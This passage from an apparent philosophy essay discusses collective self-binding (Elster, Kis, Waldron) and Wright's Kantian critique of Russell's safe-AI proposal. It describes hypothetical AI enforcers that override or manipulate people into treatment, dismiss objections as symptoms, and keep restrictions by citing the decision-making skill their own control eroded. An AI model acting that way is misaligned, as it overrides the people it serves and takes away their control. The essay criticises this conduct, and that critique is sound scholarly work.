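A restriction can also benefit people without being self-imposed. Elster admits he missed this distinction when he explained periodic elections as a way for voters to protect themselves against their own impulsiveness. Elections may have that effect, he says, but no electorate ever set them up for that purpose. The makers of a nationwide AI could easily make the same mistake. If people were healthier after ten years, the makers might say that the population had wisely bound itself, when they would know only that the restriction had worked.

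Elster also points to a practical difference between individuals and societies. Someone who inherits money and is afraid of squandering it can buy a certificate that he can't cash for a year, and the bank will hold him to it. Apart from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, a society has no outside party to hold it to its commitments, so it can usually undo them. A sufficiently powerful AI might be able to enforce them. That would make collective self-binding effective, but a later majority with good reasons to reverse a decision might be unable to do so. Elster quotes Tocqueville, who helped draft the French constitution of 1848 and thought it less dangerous to make orderly change easy than to try to make a form of government permanent.

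He accepts that genuine collective self-binding sometimes happens. Hungary's parliament created a constitutional court in 1989–90 and let it strike down parliamentary legislation. This counts as self-binding because the people who voted for the court were limiting their own power.

Kis is more hopeful about collective precommitment, though he sets out two objections by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. The first is that Ulysses is one person, who thinks clearly before the Sirens' song but not during it, while a community that changes its mind usually just has a different majority, and there is no reason to treat the old majority's view as the community's real opinion. The second is that judges who enforce a constitution have to interpret abstract principles, while Ulysses' men followed exact orders. Both objections apply to an AI that a country has told to make people healthier. The country's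 citizens disagree in good faith about how to live, and the AI would have to interpret the instruction thousands of times a day.

Kis replies that the same objections would count against elected parliaments, which also act on their own judgment and often against the wishes of many citizens. He thinks even a community of perfectly rational people can have good reason to commit itself to a procedure that is more likely to reach correct decisions, as long as it keeps adequate control over whoever it authorizes. If he is right, a country might legitimately pass an AI's health rules into law, but that would not make the rules each smoker's own instruction. People who live together need a single procedure for making laws because they cannot act together without one, but they don't need a single answer about whether to smoke.

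### The patient who "really wants" the treatment

An AI could avoid the problem of majorities by overriding each person's choices based on her own preferences. In *Humanity Compatible*, the philosopher Ava Thomas Wright (2023) thinks Stuart Russell's influential proposal for safe AI might lead to this. Russell wants machines to pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Following economists, he understands objectives as preferences over complete future lives. The machine would infer these preferences, relying on behaviour as evidence in the way Li criticized, and then help people satisfy them.

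Wright imagines refusing a treatment she needs because she is afraid of the pain, even though she knows it would serve her overall good. She thinks that under the economic model, her refusal can only count as an error that better information would correct. A machine built on the model might therefore conclude that she "really wants" the treatment, and force or manipulate her into having it. She thinks that if the machine had also learned that she strongly objects to manipulation, it would at best treat her like a child who won't take her medicine.

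Her alternative comes from Immanuel Kant. People can act for moral reasons as well as to get what they want, and Kant calls this capacity their humanity and bases their rights on it. On a Kantian account, Wright is acting irrationally rather than making a factual error, because she knows she ought to have the treatment but is giving in to fear. A Kantian machine would assume that she has willed her own happiness and recognize that the treatment serves that end, but it would not conclude that she has willed the treatment. It would respect her refusal first and then help her with the fear, perhaps by finding out whether a stronger anaesthetic is available or whether a friend could sit with her.

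The other machine might offer the same anaesthetic. Wright objects that it would do so to get her to accept the treatment without protest, valuing her choice only as a means to her overall good. The two machines would differ visibly if the help failed and she still refused.

Russell's defenders can reply that a machine uncertain about her objectives has a reason to consult her before it acts, as Russell intended. But that reason weakens as the machine becomes more confident, and it may have years of data about her. A designer could also give great weight to her preference for making the final decision, so that the machine would usually stop when she refused. But it would stop only when that preference outweighed the reasons to continue, just as Fatima's friend returned her keys only because her wish happened to outweigh the risk.

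Wright describes a danger she sees in a design, and she reports no machine that has behaved this way. Her principle also gives less guidance in version two of the betting case, where the woman has willed two incompatible things, one at noon and one at half past eleven. It is clearer about the other versions, because wishing one didn't want to bet is not the same as willing that an agent refuse the bet, just as willing one's own happiness is not the same as willing the treatment. The Kantian machine attributes an end to the patient that she may never have mentioned, but it uses this only to decide what help to offer, so she can turn the help down if the machine is wrong about her.

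### When respect has become a label

An enforcer may claim to respect people's wishes long after it has stopped consulting them. One sign is that it can describe what a person would want if she were calmer or better informed, but cannot name an occasion when she asked for this. Conly observes that supporters of motorcycle helmet laws tend to say riders would want helmets if they knew the danger. When it turns out that many riders do know, the supporters say those riders don't really appreciate it. An enforcer that argues this way can keep raising the standard for being informed until only people who agree with it qualify.

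Another sign is that the agent treats objections as symptoms. Some objections are symptoms, and many of the people with bipolar disorder who supported self-binding said this about their own. But a patient with a directive has described in advance the states in which she wants others to discount her objections. Without such a description, an agent might classify an angry request to end a restriction as craving and a calm one as rationalization. It would then count twenty requests as twenty lapses, and would have a stronger case for continuing the restriction than if the person had said nothing.

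There may also be no way for her to end the restriction. One can test for this by asking the enforcer, before any dispute begins, what would convince it that she had changed her mind. If its only answer is that she would stop asking to bet, she will be allowed to bet only once she no longer wants to. An enforcer that treats her thanks as proof that it was right, and her complaints as proof that she still needs the restriction, also rules out any evidence that it is wrong.

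Krook recalls that slave owners in the American South defended slavery by saying that the people they enslaved were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Krook infers that people without freedom cannot be truly happy, but that is doubtful and comes close to deciding for them what they feel. It is enough to say that people's contentment under a restriction does not show that they consented to it.

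Krook also expects people to lose the ability to make decisions if machines make them for long enough. If so, an enforcer's case would improve with time for the bad reason that its own control had made people worse at deciding. A woman whose agent had managed all her spending for ten years might handle money worse than she did at the start, and the agent could cite this as grounds for refusing when she asked for control back.

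An outside reviewer could check an agent's records for all of this by sampling its refusals, looking for each person's stated authorization, and counting how often the agent gave way to an objection. If she found no authorizations and no cases of giving way, the company could still try to show, as Conly would, that its refusals did people more good than harm.
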